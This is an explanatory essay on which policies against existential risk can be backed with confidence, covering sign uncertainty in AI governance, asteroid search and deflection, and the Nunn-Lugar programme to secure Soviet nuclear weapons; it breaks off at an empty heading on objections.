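# Policies for reducing existential risk: which can be backed with confidence, and how the list may grow

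## What it means to be confident in a policy against existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and large asteroids. Scientists, officials and campaigners have proposed many policies to reduce these risks, including telescopes that look for asteroids, money to secure nuclear weapons, checks on orders of synthetic DNA, audits of AI companies and a halt to developing the most capable AI. Specialists agree on only a few of these policies. People who agree that a danger is real and urgent may still disagree about whether a given law would reduce or increase it, because they have different ideas of how the catastrophe would happen.

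### The basic terms

The definition of existential risk goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. In the first, humanity dies out, as it would if an engineered virus killed everyone. In the second, humanity survives but stagnates permanently, for instance because civilisation collapses and never recovers. In the third, it reaches a very advanced state of technology, but in a form that is bad beyond repair. In the fourth, it reaches such a state in a good form and then ruins it.

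A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm across the world, from which humanity might still recover. To show how this differs from an existential risk, Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everybody. The first war is a global catastrophe if the survivors eventually rebuild, and the second is an existential catastrophe. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between the first war and peace, because the second war also destroys all the history that might have followed.

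In a December 2022 law, now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, Congress limited "existential risk" to outcomes that would end in human extinction. Bostrom's definition also includes a permanent collapse that left some people alive, which the law would class as only "global catastrophic." Philosophers disagree about the wording too. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by Hilary Greaves, discusses, among other things, whether the definition should be based on a loss of potential or a loss of expected value.

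A policy lever is something a government or institution can do to change a risk, such as passing a law, setting a budget, signing a treaty or adopting a standard. One example is requiring sellers of synthetic DNA by law to check their customers. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), from the American research institute RAND, uses the term for the near-term actions that decision-makers can combine into a strategy.

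An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce the risk" and less specific than a single project. "Require audits of AI developers" is one example. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* gives "develop better/cheaper malaria vaccines" as a comparable goal in global health. The think tank sent its survey to 229 people in late 2022, received 107 replies, and asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals. There are many candidates, but it is hard to tell which would help.

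### When nobody knows which way a policy points

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of work on AI risk, faced this problem early. Luke Muehlhauser led its grants on AI governance, meaning the norms, laws and institutions that affect how people develop and use AI. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), he cited the American programme that dismantled Soviet nuclear weapons as evidence that good governance of a technology can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk. He then explained why it was hard to find goals for AI governance that would clearly do the same.

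Muehlhauser was unsure whether achieving some policy goals would be good or bad, a problem he called sign uncertainty, after the plus or minus sign in front of an effect. His leading example was tighter AI regulation. Rules in the United States and Europe might lower the risk of catastrophe, but they might also raise it if they gave an advantage to AI development in states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Another example was faster AI development. Economic growth might help by making politics less of a struggle over fixed shares, but speed would leave less time to test systems and work out how to govern them. He was also unsure whether anyone could achieve either goal.

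A footnote to the post shows how a risk of harm raises the cost of a grant's expected benefit. In its example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at a cost of $25,000 per unit. If the grant instead has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm and only a 40% chance of doing nothing, its expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units. The cost per unit doubles to $50,000, even though the grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm.

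The same sum works for any chance of harm. If that chance is *q*, the grant is worth 40 − 100*q* units.

| Chance of 100 units of harm | Expected value (units) | Price of one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | $25,000 |
| 10% | 30 | about $33,000 |
| 20% | 20 | $50,000 |
| 30% | 10 | $100,000 |
| 35% | 5 | $200,000 |
| 40% | 0 | no price buys a unit |
| 50% | −10 | the money does net harm |

The harm and the benefit are the same size in this example, so the value reaches zero when the chance of harm is 40%, equal to the chance of benefit. A funder with a minimum standard would reject the grant at a much lower chance of harm. If it would pay at most $40,000 a unit, a 15% chance of harm would already bring the grant to that limit. Open Philanthropy had such a standard, though it had not settled the threshold for grants aimed at the long-term future. Muehlhauser reported that sign uncertainty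 often lowered a goal's estimated value too far for it to be a priority, and added that this reasoning is ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Assuming that the possible harm and benefit are equal in size is generous. In *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea argue that if a few charitable projects do vastly more good than the average, as many philanthropists believe, then a few probably do vastly more harm as well. One of their reasons is crowding out. A person who takes on an important project may keep a more competent person from noticing the need, and the loss can then be as large as the good that success would have done. In Muehlhauser's example, a possible harm of 200 units lowers the break-even chance from 40% to 20%, and a possible harm of 1,000 units lowers it to 4%.

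The larger problem is that the percentages are invented. For a real law on AI, nobody can say whether the chance of harm is 5% or 45%. The grant in the example would be worth 35 units if the chance were 5%, but −5 units if it were 45%. Analysts call it deep uncertainty when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for estimating them.

Research looks attractive in this position. If a study could show beforehand whether the $1 million grant would do harm, the funder could withhold it in those cases, and the expected value would rise from 20 units back to 40. The study would therefore be worth 20 units. Open Philanthropy spent part of its money on research into which intermediate goals would have a good effect. It also backed a few aims it had come to believe in, such as better methods for gaining strong assurance that an advanced AI system will work as intended. But in 2020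 it had no concrete list of such goals, because its expectations were still changing too much.

### The search for an obvious policy

A year before Muehlhauser's post, Eli Rose asked whether any action was free of this problem in *What actions would obviously decrease x-risk?* (2019), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Rose counted an action as "obvious" if the person proposing it thought it would very likely lower existential risk and expected that belief to be uncontroversial. Groups could also act together. For example, a cut in the American nuclear arsenal alone might raise the risk, but an agreed cut by the United States and Russia might qualify.

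Ben West suggested seed banks and work on foods that people could eat after a global disaster. Max Daniel disagreed, arguing that if governments know their populations could eat after a nuclear war, the war looks less damaging and may become more likely. Decision-makers may also feel safe and neglect better protections. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency of people who feel protected from a harm to take less care to avoid it.

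Daniel responded to other proposals the same way. He suggested that research on faster vaccines might produce knowledge that someone could misuse, and that easier communication between world leaders might leave them less time to think and more chances to send a rash message. Another contributor raised doubts about peace, noting that great wars had reduced inequality and that the United Nations came out of one, but concluded that peace was probably good on balance.

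West objected that this kind of criticism applies to everything. If a seed bank is disqualified because it might distract people from a better project, then "basically nothing is obviously good". Daniel agreed, at least if the bar for obviousness is high enough and good strictly means long-run well-being summed over everyone. He saw no principled reason to exclude indirect effects, since if a seed bank somehow led to a nuclear war, the deaths would matter just as much as if it had caused them directly.

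A contributor named Khorton proposed a lower standard, first looking for actions that are better than doing nothing, which is hard enough, and ranking them afterwards. Daniel replied that his doubt extended even to this comparison, and that "nothing is obviously better than doing nothing". He imagined a world in which nobody sets up a seed bank, a journalist writes an article deploring the lack of one, and a reader who had planned to be an astronaut builds two. He admitted that this was highly unlikely, but argued that its possibility was enough to show that the benefit of the first seed bank was not obvious.

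Daniel's two kinds of example deserve different weight. We have reason to expect moral hazard to push in one direction, because people who feel safer do tend to take more risks. We have no such reason in the journalist's story. An article praising an existing seed bank could just as well inspire somebody to build two more, and with no ground to think either outcome likelier, a person deciding today can treat them as cancelling out. Greaves defends this sort of reasoning in *Cluelessness*, a paper on how to act when most consequences are unpredictable. She holds that simple, unforeseeable side effects pose no real problem, and that the hard cases are more complex.

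In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that many relevant futures are ones nobody has yet conceived of, and that once we take these into account, we cannot compare strategies. If he is right, we cannot say whether having the seed bank is better or worse than not having it.

But this result does not support inaction. Doing nothing also has unforeseen effects, and Daniel's argument does not show that it is obviously better than a seed bank. Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh make this point about climate-altering technologies in a case study printed with Beckstead and Ord's *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (2014). Once such a technology exists, they argue, choosing not to use it is still a decision with long-term consequences. A standard that rules out every option, including waiting, cannot help anyone choose.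 Daniel acknowledged that his perspective might not be useful for every question.

### Three questions for any policy

A usable standard for confidence in a policy has to ask for more than that the policy sounds sensible, but less than that it is obviously good. It can treat far-fetched stories about the policy's effects as cancelling each other out, while still taking moral hazard, displacement and misuse seriously. Three questions are mostly enough to separate these serious risks from the far-fetched ones.

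1. Does the policy lower the risk under each serious view of how catastrophe would come?
2. What evidence shows that it works?
3. If it is a mistake, can it be undone?

A view is serious, for this purpose, if informed people hold it and can describe the steps by which the catastrophe would happen. Muehlhauser's example of regulation shows that a policy's value can depend on which serious view is right. If catastrophe is most likely to come from a careless AI company in a country that can regulate it, strict rules there should help. If it is more likely to come from a careless company in another country, the same rules may do harm by letting that company take the lead. Refining the wording of the rules will not necessarily settle which view is right.

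A policy is robust if it does acceptably well on every serious view, even if it is not the best policy on any of them. RAND's analysts recommended robustness for decisions where much about the future is unknowable and many parties have to agree. They also warned that people rarely find a strategy that performs well in all plausible futures and by everyone's values. The question about direction will therefore often have only a partial answer, and it is useful to know which view the policy fails on and how badly.

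Assurances that a policy won't backfire should also be discounted somewhat. Bostrom observes that when an analysis gives a disaster a tiny probability, the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake may be far larger. Suppose experts put the chance of a policy backfiring at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that their reasoning is flawed, in which case the true chance is one in ten. The overall chance is then about one in a thousand, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

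Evidence is scarce because nobody can learn from extinction the way governments learned, partly from accidents, to make aircraft and medicines safer. Beckstead and Ord conclude that governments must prepare responses while both the threats and the remedies are still speculative, and they expect this to make consensus hard to reach. Humanity's survival for about 2,000 centuries is some evidence about natural dangers. If those dangers had carried a 1-in-500 chance of ending the species each century, the odds of surviving this long would be under 2%. No comparable record exists for engineered viruses or advanced AI.

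People can usually test only part of the chain between a policy and the catastrophe. With a seed vault, a botanist can check whether seeds still germinate after thirty years, and planners can rehearse getting them to farmers. But people can only argue about whether the survivors of a real nuclear war would reach the vault, and whether its existence had made the war more likely. It is reasonable to be more confident in a policy when less of the chain rests on inference rather than observation.

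Being able to undo a mistake raises a policy's expected value. The grant discussed earlier had a 40% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, so its expected value was 20 units. If the funder could notice the harm and stop it halfway, the loss would be 50 units, and the expected value would rise to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 50) = 30. RAND's analysts favour adaptive strategies for this reason. For example, a firm can try a new product in a test market, then expand or withdraw it depending on sales. The analysts also note that decision-makers can feign this flexibility to put off a hard choice.

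Repealing a law does not always reverse its effects. If regulation has driven AI companies abroad, repeal may not bring them back, and a laboratory cannot recall a dangerous method it has published. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe an especially bad case. Reflective particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, but if people came to rely on them and then suddenly stopped using them, the warming might return with catastrophic speed. Reversibility also has a drawback, because it makes a policy easier for its opponents to withdraw.

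### Confidence, size and the odds of passing

Confidence that a policy would help is different from a belief that it would help much, and both are different from the chance that a government will adopt it. People easily confuse the three, partly because a single expected value combines them. For example, one hypothetical policy is almost certain to help, would lower existential risk by one in a million, and has a 90% chance of passing. Another has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one in a thousand, a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, and a 5% chance of passing. The first policy's expected reduction in risk is about 0.9 in a million. The second's is 200 in a million if it passes, or 10 in a million after accounting for the chance that it doesn't. The second policy therefore has about eleven times the expected value of the first, even though we can be much less confident that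 it would help.

A low chance of passing shrinks a good policy's expected value towards zero but cannot make it negative unless the campaign itself does damage, whereas doubt about whether the policy would help or harm can. A funder willing to back long shots may therefore accept poor odds of adoption but still refuse a proposal that might do harm. Muehlhauser described his own foundation's position this way, saying it could accommodate more failures that had no impact than failures that did harm.

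Confidence in a policy matters even when a riskier policy has a higher estimated value, partly because that estimate depends on probabilities which, for most of these policies, nobody can defend against a determined critic. Legislation also needs allies, and people who disagree about how the world might end can all support a measure that would help in each of the scenarios they have in mind. In the 2019 thread, Khorton suggested that talented people might also join the effort if someone offered them a task that was uncontroversially better than nothing.

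One proposal in the same thread, a system to protect the Earth from asteroids, shows that people can have some confidence in a policy without expecting a large benefit, and that this confidence can fail. A contributor named Linch called it the only answer on the page that seemed correct with even moderate confidence, and thought it a pity that the expected value was so low. In August 2021, Linch added a correction saying that the effect now seemed more likely to be negative than positive.

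## Finding asteroids and deflecting them

Protecting the Earth from asteroids means finding any that are on a collision course and deflecting them. Decades of counting and tracking asteroids support the search. Deflection is more doubtful. A system that can move asteroids away from the Earth can also move them towards it, an argument that helped change Linch's mind.

### The American surveys

A near-Earth object is an asteroid or comet whose orbit comes within about 48 million kilometres of the Earth's. The harm one could do depends mainly on its size. The object that exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013 was 18 metres across and injured more than 1,000 people. One 140 metres across could devastate a region. *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro, 1994) puts the rough threshold for a global catastrophe at 1.5 kilometres. An impact of that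 size would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and end agriculture, and would probably kill more than a billion people.

In 1994 a committee of the US House of Representatives asked NASA to catalogue within ten years the objects wider than 1 kilometre that cross the Earth's orbit (NASA Office of Inspector General, *NASA’s Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards*). NASA aimed to catalogue 90% of them. In 2005 Congress set a harder goal of finding 90% of the objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020.

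NASA met the first goal and missed the second. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) counts 874 known asteroids wider than 1 kilometre and estimates that 50 remain, so astronomers have found about 95%. They have found 11,373 wider than 140 metres, or 45%, and an estimated 14,000 remain. That share was 24% in 2014, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). These percentages depend on estimates of how many asteroids exist, which vary. Grav (2023) used a model of past surveys and put the share found of those wider than 140 metres at 38%.

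The search for asteroids is cheap for a space programme. NASA's budget for it was $41 million in fiscal year 2025, which paid for telescope surveys in Arizona and Hawaii, orbit calculations and some research on deflection. Six in ten Americans call asteroid monitoring a top priority for NASA. Even so, the search is decades behind schedule, and in May 2025 the agency's planetary defence office had one full-time civil servant.

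### How a discovery lowers the risk

Once astronomers have tracked an asteroid well, they can calculate where it will be for the next century, and they nearly always find that it will miss Earth. The remaining risk comes mostly from objects that nobody has tracked.

Suppose that before anyone looked, the chance of a civilisation-threatening impact in the next century was 1 in 5,000, the figure Sagan and Ostro used. NASA's numbers imply about 924 asteroids wider than 1 kilometre. If each is equally likely to be the one that hits, each accounts for 1/924 of the risk, or about 1 in 4.6 million. Showing that an asteroid will not hit removes that much risk. Astronomers have found 874 of them and know of none that will hit the Earth this century, so the remaining 50 leave a risk of 50/924 × 1/5,000, or about 1 in 92,000.

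The same calculation works for smaller objects. Nesvorný (2024) estimates a 4.5% chance that an object wider than 140 metres will hit the Earth this millennium, or about 1 in 220 per century.

| Asteroids | Chance of impact per century, none found | With those found by August 2025 | With 90% found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 92,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Over 140 m | 1 in 220 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 2,200 |

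These figures are a little too reassuring, because the objects still missing are disproportionately hard to detect. Many are dark, or approach from the direction of the Sun, where ground-based telescopes cannot see them. In July 2019 astronomers discovered an asteroid at least 60 metres wide on the day it passed inside the Moon's orbit. A year later they found another only after it had passed.

Comets are a larger gap. Those from the outer solar system arrive with a few months' warning, and Sagan and Ostro thought comets might make up as much as a quarter of the serious hazard. If the asteroid risk was originally 1 in 5,000 and comets made up a quarter of the total, the comet risk would be about 1 in 15,000. That is six times the risk now left from large asteroids, and the surveys have barely reduced the comet risk.

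Discovering an asteroid can also temporarily raise the estimated risk. After astronomers found the asteroid 2024 YR4, they calculated that it might hit the Earth in December 2032. The estimated chance rose to 3.1% by 18 February 2025 and fell to 0.36% three days later, according to *NASA'dan Dünya için hayati karar*, from the Turkish outlet TGRT Haber. More observations soon reduced the estimate to a negligible level.

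As observations improve, the estimated chance of an impact normally rises before it drops to almost nothing. If an asteroid could cross the Earth's path anywhere along a line a million kilometres long, and the Earth covers 12,700 kilometres of that line, the chance of a hit is about 1.3%. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%. When the line shrinks again and the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost nothing.

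### The NEO Surveyor telescope

At the rate of the past decade, NASA would need more than 20 years to find 90% of the objects over 140 metres. The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids* estimates 30 years. NASA is therefore building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect asteroids' heat rather than the sunlight they reflect. It can detect dark objects, look closer to the Sun than ground telescopes can, and measure sizes more accurately. NASA requires it to find at least two-thirds of the potentially hazardous objects over 140 metres within five years, and hopes to reach 90% in ten to twelve years.

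A funding shortage has already delayed the planned launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, found in 2026 that the project was keeping to this revised budget and schedule but had thin reserves. Faulty detectors and a test chamber that wasn't ready had used up some of its spare time. The team had also learned that it might need three observations, rather than two, to track an object's orbit well enough. In late October, NASA (2026) reported progress on the sunshade, the spacecraft's largest component.

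NASA has committed to a launch by June 2028, though when it bought the rocket it was aiming for September 2027 at the earliest. With either date, the 90% goal would be met in the late 2030s or around 2040, about two decades after Congress's deadline.

### What the DART test showed

In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid to see how far it would move. The Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) hit Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one called Didymos, at about 22,500 kilometres an hour. The pair made a convenient target because astronomers could time Dimorphos's short orbits and detect a change within weeks, whereas a slight push to a lone asteroid takes years to show up in its path around the Sun.

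Before the impact, Dimorphos took 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit. NASA had defined success as changing that time by at least 73 seconds. If Dimorphos had only absorbed the spacecraft's momentum, the change would have been about 7 minutes. The measured change was 32 minutes, because the impact also blasted rock backwards off the surface and, like a rocket's exhaust, the rock pushed the asteroid forwards.

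The method has worked on one asteroid about 160 metres wide, but engineers can't yet predict the size of the push precisely, because it depends on what the asteroid is made of and how firmly it holds together. The European Space Agency launched a probe called Hera in October 2024 to examine Dimorphos. Scientists will have another chance to learn in April 2029, when Apophis, an asteroid over 300 metres wide, passes within about 32,000 kilometres of the Earth. NASA had planned to send an existing spacecraft to study it, but the agency's budget request for 2026 proposed cancelling the visit.

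Nobody has turned the test into a working defence. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February, citing a talk by NASA's planetary defence officer, that there was no way to deflect asteroids that surveys had not yet found.

### The deflection dilemma

Sagan and Ostro supported the search for asteroids but opposed building systems to deflect them before they were needed. They argued that anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from Earth can also steer a harmless one toward it. They worried less about war between states than about a tyrant or fanatic who wanted to kill indiscriminately, and pointed out that Hitler had ordered the destruction of Germany itself in 1945.

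Sagan and Ostro also wrote a 1994 paper with Alan Harris and Gregory Canavan, which Ben Harack summarised in the thread that Rose began. The paper found that a system able to change an asteroid's speed by about 1 metre per second would have around 100 chances for misuse for every chance to save the Earth.

A rough calculation, ignoring the Earth's gravity and the details of the orbits, shows where such a ratio comes from. An asteroid that gains 1 metre per second drifts about 63,000 kilometres from its old path in two years, or ten times the Earth's radius. The system is needed only for asteroids that would hit the Earth, passing within one radius of its centre, but it could also divert into the Earth an asteroid that would have passed up to about ten radii away. A circle ten times as wide has a hundred times the area, so about a hundred times as many asteroids pass through it. The ratio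 grows with the square of the distance the system can move an asteroid, so a powerful system built for emergencies is the most dangerous.

DART was far below this level. It changed Dimorphos's speed by roughly 3 millimetres per second, which adds up to a shift of about 950 kilometres over ten years, or a seventh of the Earth's radius. Orbital effects can make the shift a few times larger, but a single spacecraft like DART could not push a large asteroid off a collision course with the Earth, or onto one, without very long notice.

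The case for waiting to build a deflector has become stronger since 1994. If astronomers find a dangerous asteroid decades before it arrives, there is time to build one then. A ready deflector helps only against an object found too late for that, and among large asteroids, that object would almost certainly be one of the 50 still undiscovered. On the figures above, a ready deflector could remove a risk of at most about 1 in 92,000 per century. If the chance that someone would use it to cause a similar catastrophe is higher than that, building it makes the world less safe. Nobody can measure that chance, and it could easily be lower or higher.

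### Ord's reply

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts much of this in *The Precipice* (2020). He calls a self-inflicted impact "extremely unlikely", but says it may still be a bigger risk than a natural one. He replies, in a passage a contributor to the thread quoted, that some methods are harder to misuse. A nuclear explosion can knock an asteroid off course but is too crude to aim it at a particular country, so nuclear methods might be the best to develop.

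Aiming an asteroid at the Earth takes more precision than deflecting one away from it. A defender only has to make the asteroid miss, so it doesn't matter if the push is twice as strong as planned. An attacker who wants to hit the Earth with an asteroid due to pass ten Earth radii away has to get the push right to within about 10%. A single explosion is unlikely to be that accurate, and so is a single collision, since DART's impact moved its target more than expected.

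However, Sagan and Ostro thought a single explosion was also a bad way to defend the Earth, because it might break the asteroid up or push it by the wrong amount. They recommended "herding" it with a series of smaller blasts and checking its orbit after each one, which would give an attacker as much control as a defender. Ord's method is therefore safest from misuse when it uses a single explosion, which is also when it is least dependable as a defence. Someone trying to end civilisation with an asteroid more than a kilometre wide would not need to aim at a particular country.

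Another reply is that no government would want such a weapon. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* rejects the fear, known in the Cold War as "Ivan's Hammer". An asteroid would take years to arrive, other countries might see it coming, and a state with the rockets and warheads to move one could already destroy its enemies within the hour. These reasons make military use very unlikely. They apply less to a leader who wants everybody dead, though he would have to keep a space programme loyal to that aim for years.

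Harack and Kyle Laskowski concluded that international rules could reduce the danger to almost nothing, but that technical choices alone could not. Sagan and Ostro were more pessimistic, and thought that restricting the technology to the United Nations was "wildly unrealistic" at the time. This disagreement matters less while no deflection system exists.

### Two separate judgements

The search for asteroids does well on all three questions from the previous section. It helps on nearly every view of the danger, astronomers can check their predictions each time an asteroid returns, and a government can stop funding it at any time. The catalogue is permanent, however, and would help anyone looking for an asteroid to misuse. Sagan and Ostro estimated that with 100 known objects of about a kilometre, roughly one a century would pass close enough to divert. With today's total, the same scaling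 gives about nine a century. But nobody could misuse the catalogue this way without a deflector, so Sagan and Ostro could support the search while opposing a deflector.

Whether a deflection policy can be backed with confidence depends on how powerful the system is. Tests like DART are reasonable because they add knowledge about stopping asteroids that could destroy a city, and they leave no working system for someone to seize. A permanent system able to move large asteroids at short notice can't be backed with confidence. It would lower the natural risk but raise the risk of human misuse by an unknown amount, so it might increase the total risk. It would also be hard to undo. If it relied on nuclear weapons in space, governments would first have to relax the 1963 and 1967 treaties that forbid them, and might not be able to restore the ban.

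The asteroid search is well supported, but it can reduce existential risk only slightly. Most of the objects NEO Surveyor finds will be large enough to ruin only a region, and even a 1.5-kilometre impact would probably leave survivors. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in a million from an asteroid or comet, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human aims. The last two figures are personal judgements, not based on anything comparable to a count of asteroids. But if they are even roughly right, a policy that cut the AI risk by a thousandth of its size would reduce existential risk a hundred times as much as eliminating the risk from asteroids and comets.

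## Securing Soviet nuclear weapons after 1991

Muehlhauser's example of successful governance is the American programme to dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons, which began as the Soviet Union was collapsing. According to Open Philanthropy, the country had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, over 600 tonnes of nuclear material and more than a million people working at nuclear sites. Under the Nunn-Lugar Act of December 1991, the United States paid to secure, move and dismantle much of this arsenal.

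The immediate fear was that some of the weapons would go missing. Dick Cheney, then Secretary of Defense, pointed out that if the Soviets kept control of 99% of about 25,000 weapons, 250 would still be outside their control. Carter, Miller and colleagues (1991) warned in *Soviet Nuclear Fission* that losing even 0.01%, or about three weapons, could cause more destruction than the world had seen since Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Many weapons were also about to end up in new countries. When the USSR ended, 3,429 long-range warheads were outside Russia (National Security Archive, *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991*, 2016). Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had enough to rank third, fourth and eighth among the world's nuclear powers.

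### How the law passed

Private foundations had paid for much of the thinking behind the law. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis 2013) collects accounts from the people involved and from later historians. The Carnegie Corporation of New York began a programme on avoiding nuclear war in 1983. In 1989 the MacArthur Foundation gave $5 million to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where researchers used it to develop cooperative security, an approach in which the two superpowers would secure their nuclear technology and reduce their arsenals together, and each would let the other see what it was doing. The W. Alton Jones Foundation also supported the early work. Carnegie and MacArthur then funded the task force behind *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, whose lead author was Ashton Carter of Harvard.

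Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator from Georgia, had worried about nuclear security since 1975. He told a White House forum twenty years later that a guard at an American nuclear base in Germany had slipped him a note, then told him in the barracks that some of the men guarding the weapons were on drugs. In August 1991, days after a failed coup in Moscow, Nunn asked Mikhail Gorbachev who had controlled the Soviet weapons while the plotters held Gorbachev captive. Gorbachev's answers were evasive, and Nunn decided that the United States had to help.

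Nunn's first attempt failed. Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, wanted to send humanitarian aid, and the two men combined their plans in one amendment to the defence bill. Many members of Congress saw the amendment as foreign aid to an old enemy, and the White House gave it little support. Nunn and Aspin withdrew it on 13 November.

Six days later Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter and two colleagues to meet Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator from Indiana. Carter explained how the Soviet system for controlling nuclear weapons could fail if the state collapsed. The senators' aides had been working on a similar plan, and three of them stayed with Carter to draft the bill. On 21 November he repeated his briefing over breakfast to 16 senators, and the group settled on a proposal for $500 million to transport, store and destroy Soviet weapons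 safely. The Senate passed the amendment four days later by 86 votes to 8. President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December, about two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved.

Nunn said the report had an "astounding effect" and that he and Lugar built a consensus in "three to four weeks". The dates in Soskis suggest it was faster, since the vote on the second proposal came 12 days after the withdrawal of the first.

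The report was one of several things that changed senators' minds. That same month Viktor Mikhailov, a senior Soviet nuclear official, was in Washington asking for help with weapon security and storage, according to CISAC, a research centre at Stanford. Sara Kutchesfahani, a historian whose work Soskis summarises, concluded that Soviet visitors did more than anyone to convey the urgency. Lugar's support also made the second proposal bipartisan. Carter and his colleague William Perry later admitted that some senators at the breakfast had other motives, and that Nunn had sworn Carter to secrecy about the bargaining. Soskis thinks a similar law might have passed without the report, but almost certainly later, and the delay could have been dangerous.

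### What was ready beforehand

By November 1991 the experts had a general approach and a detailed study of the Soviet control system, and they knew the politicians they needed to persuade. According to *Case study traits of contributors to a significant policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nunn and Lugar already belonged to the Carnegie-funded group on preventing proliferation. This preparation mattered because the policy window, the period in which Congress would act, lasted only a few weeks.

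But nobody had a finished programme ready. A member of Carter's Harvard centre told Kutchesfahani that Carter had not gone to the meeting to pitch a particular plan. The National Academies observe that "no one could have predicted or planned" how events would unfold in the Soviet military complex. The aides wrote the bill after the crisis had begun, and much of what it needed to work was still missing.

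The programme started slowly, partly because Congress had not provided new funds and the Pentagon had to cut other programmes to pay for it. Nunn also blamed the Bush administration, which was "rather cool to the idea at first", and the new governments, which were too disorganised to make hard decisions. Bush and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, signed the first framework agreement on 17 June 1992 (Budjeryn 2017, *Sen. Sam Nunn*). Over about two years, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan all agreed to take part (NTI 2012).

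Nunn argued that the programme helped even before the money arrived, because the Russians gave more attention to their own security once they knew Washington cared about it. His claim is plausible but hard to check, and he was the programme's sponsor.

### What the programme achieved

The Pentagon kept a running count of what the programme destroyed. These figures come from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013).

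| Item | Starting total | Done by May 2013 | Target for 2018 | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 | 82% |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 | 72% |
| Missile silos eliminated | 831 | 498 | 652 | 76% |
| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 | 155 | 100% |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 | 40 | 83% |

The programme also improved security at 24 weapons storage sites and paid for 616 train shipments of nuclear weapons. Other American agencies worked on the raw material for bombs. By 2007, 83% of Russian facilities storing weapons-usable material had received security upgrades, and 285 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled weapons had been diluted so that it could not be used in a bomb (The Foreign Service Journal, 2007). Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up all their nuclear weapons.

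These numbers are large, but they measure only the work done. A "deactivated" warhead was not necessarily destroyed, since contractors separated many warheads from their missiles and took them to secure sites in Russia. Some of the cuts would have happened anyway. According to a 1992 article from Harvard's Belfer Center, some 3,000 warheads in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus were stuck in arms-control timetables lasting several years, so part of the programme's work was helping to carry out reductions that governments had already promised.

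Nobody measured a fall in the risk of theft or nuclear war. There was no earlier rate of loss to compare with. Carter's *Reducing the Nuclear Dangers from the Former Soviet Union* acknowledged that the Soviet Union had controlled its weapons since 1949 "without a single major incident". The absence of a disaster afterwards doesn't settle whether the programme reduced the risk. If the chance that a stolen Soviet weapon would explode somewhere was 2% a year without the programme and 1% with it, the odds of 25 years without an explosion would be about 60% and 78% respectively. Twenty-five safe years are therefore only slightly better evidence for a programme that halved the risk than for one that did nothing. They do count against the most alarming estimates, since with a 10% chance each year the odds of 25 safe years would be only 7%.

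The evidence is better for steps that people could observe. Once a train has taken a warhead away from a missile base, no one can steal it from that base, and no one can launch a missile that workers have cut up. Inspectors can see whether a storage site has a working fence and alarms. It is uncertain how many thefts or launches would have happened without these steps.

Even a large reduction in the risk of theft would reduce existential risk only slightly. One stolen bomb could destroy a city but would not end civilisation unless it set off a much larger war. Dismantling missiles and submarines addresses the danger of such a war more directly, but even if the programme had met every target, 4,035 of the original 13,300 warheads would still have been active. The programme's clearest benefit was in reducing a global catastrophic risk, and its benefit against existential risk was smaller and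 less certain.

### The objections

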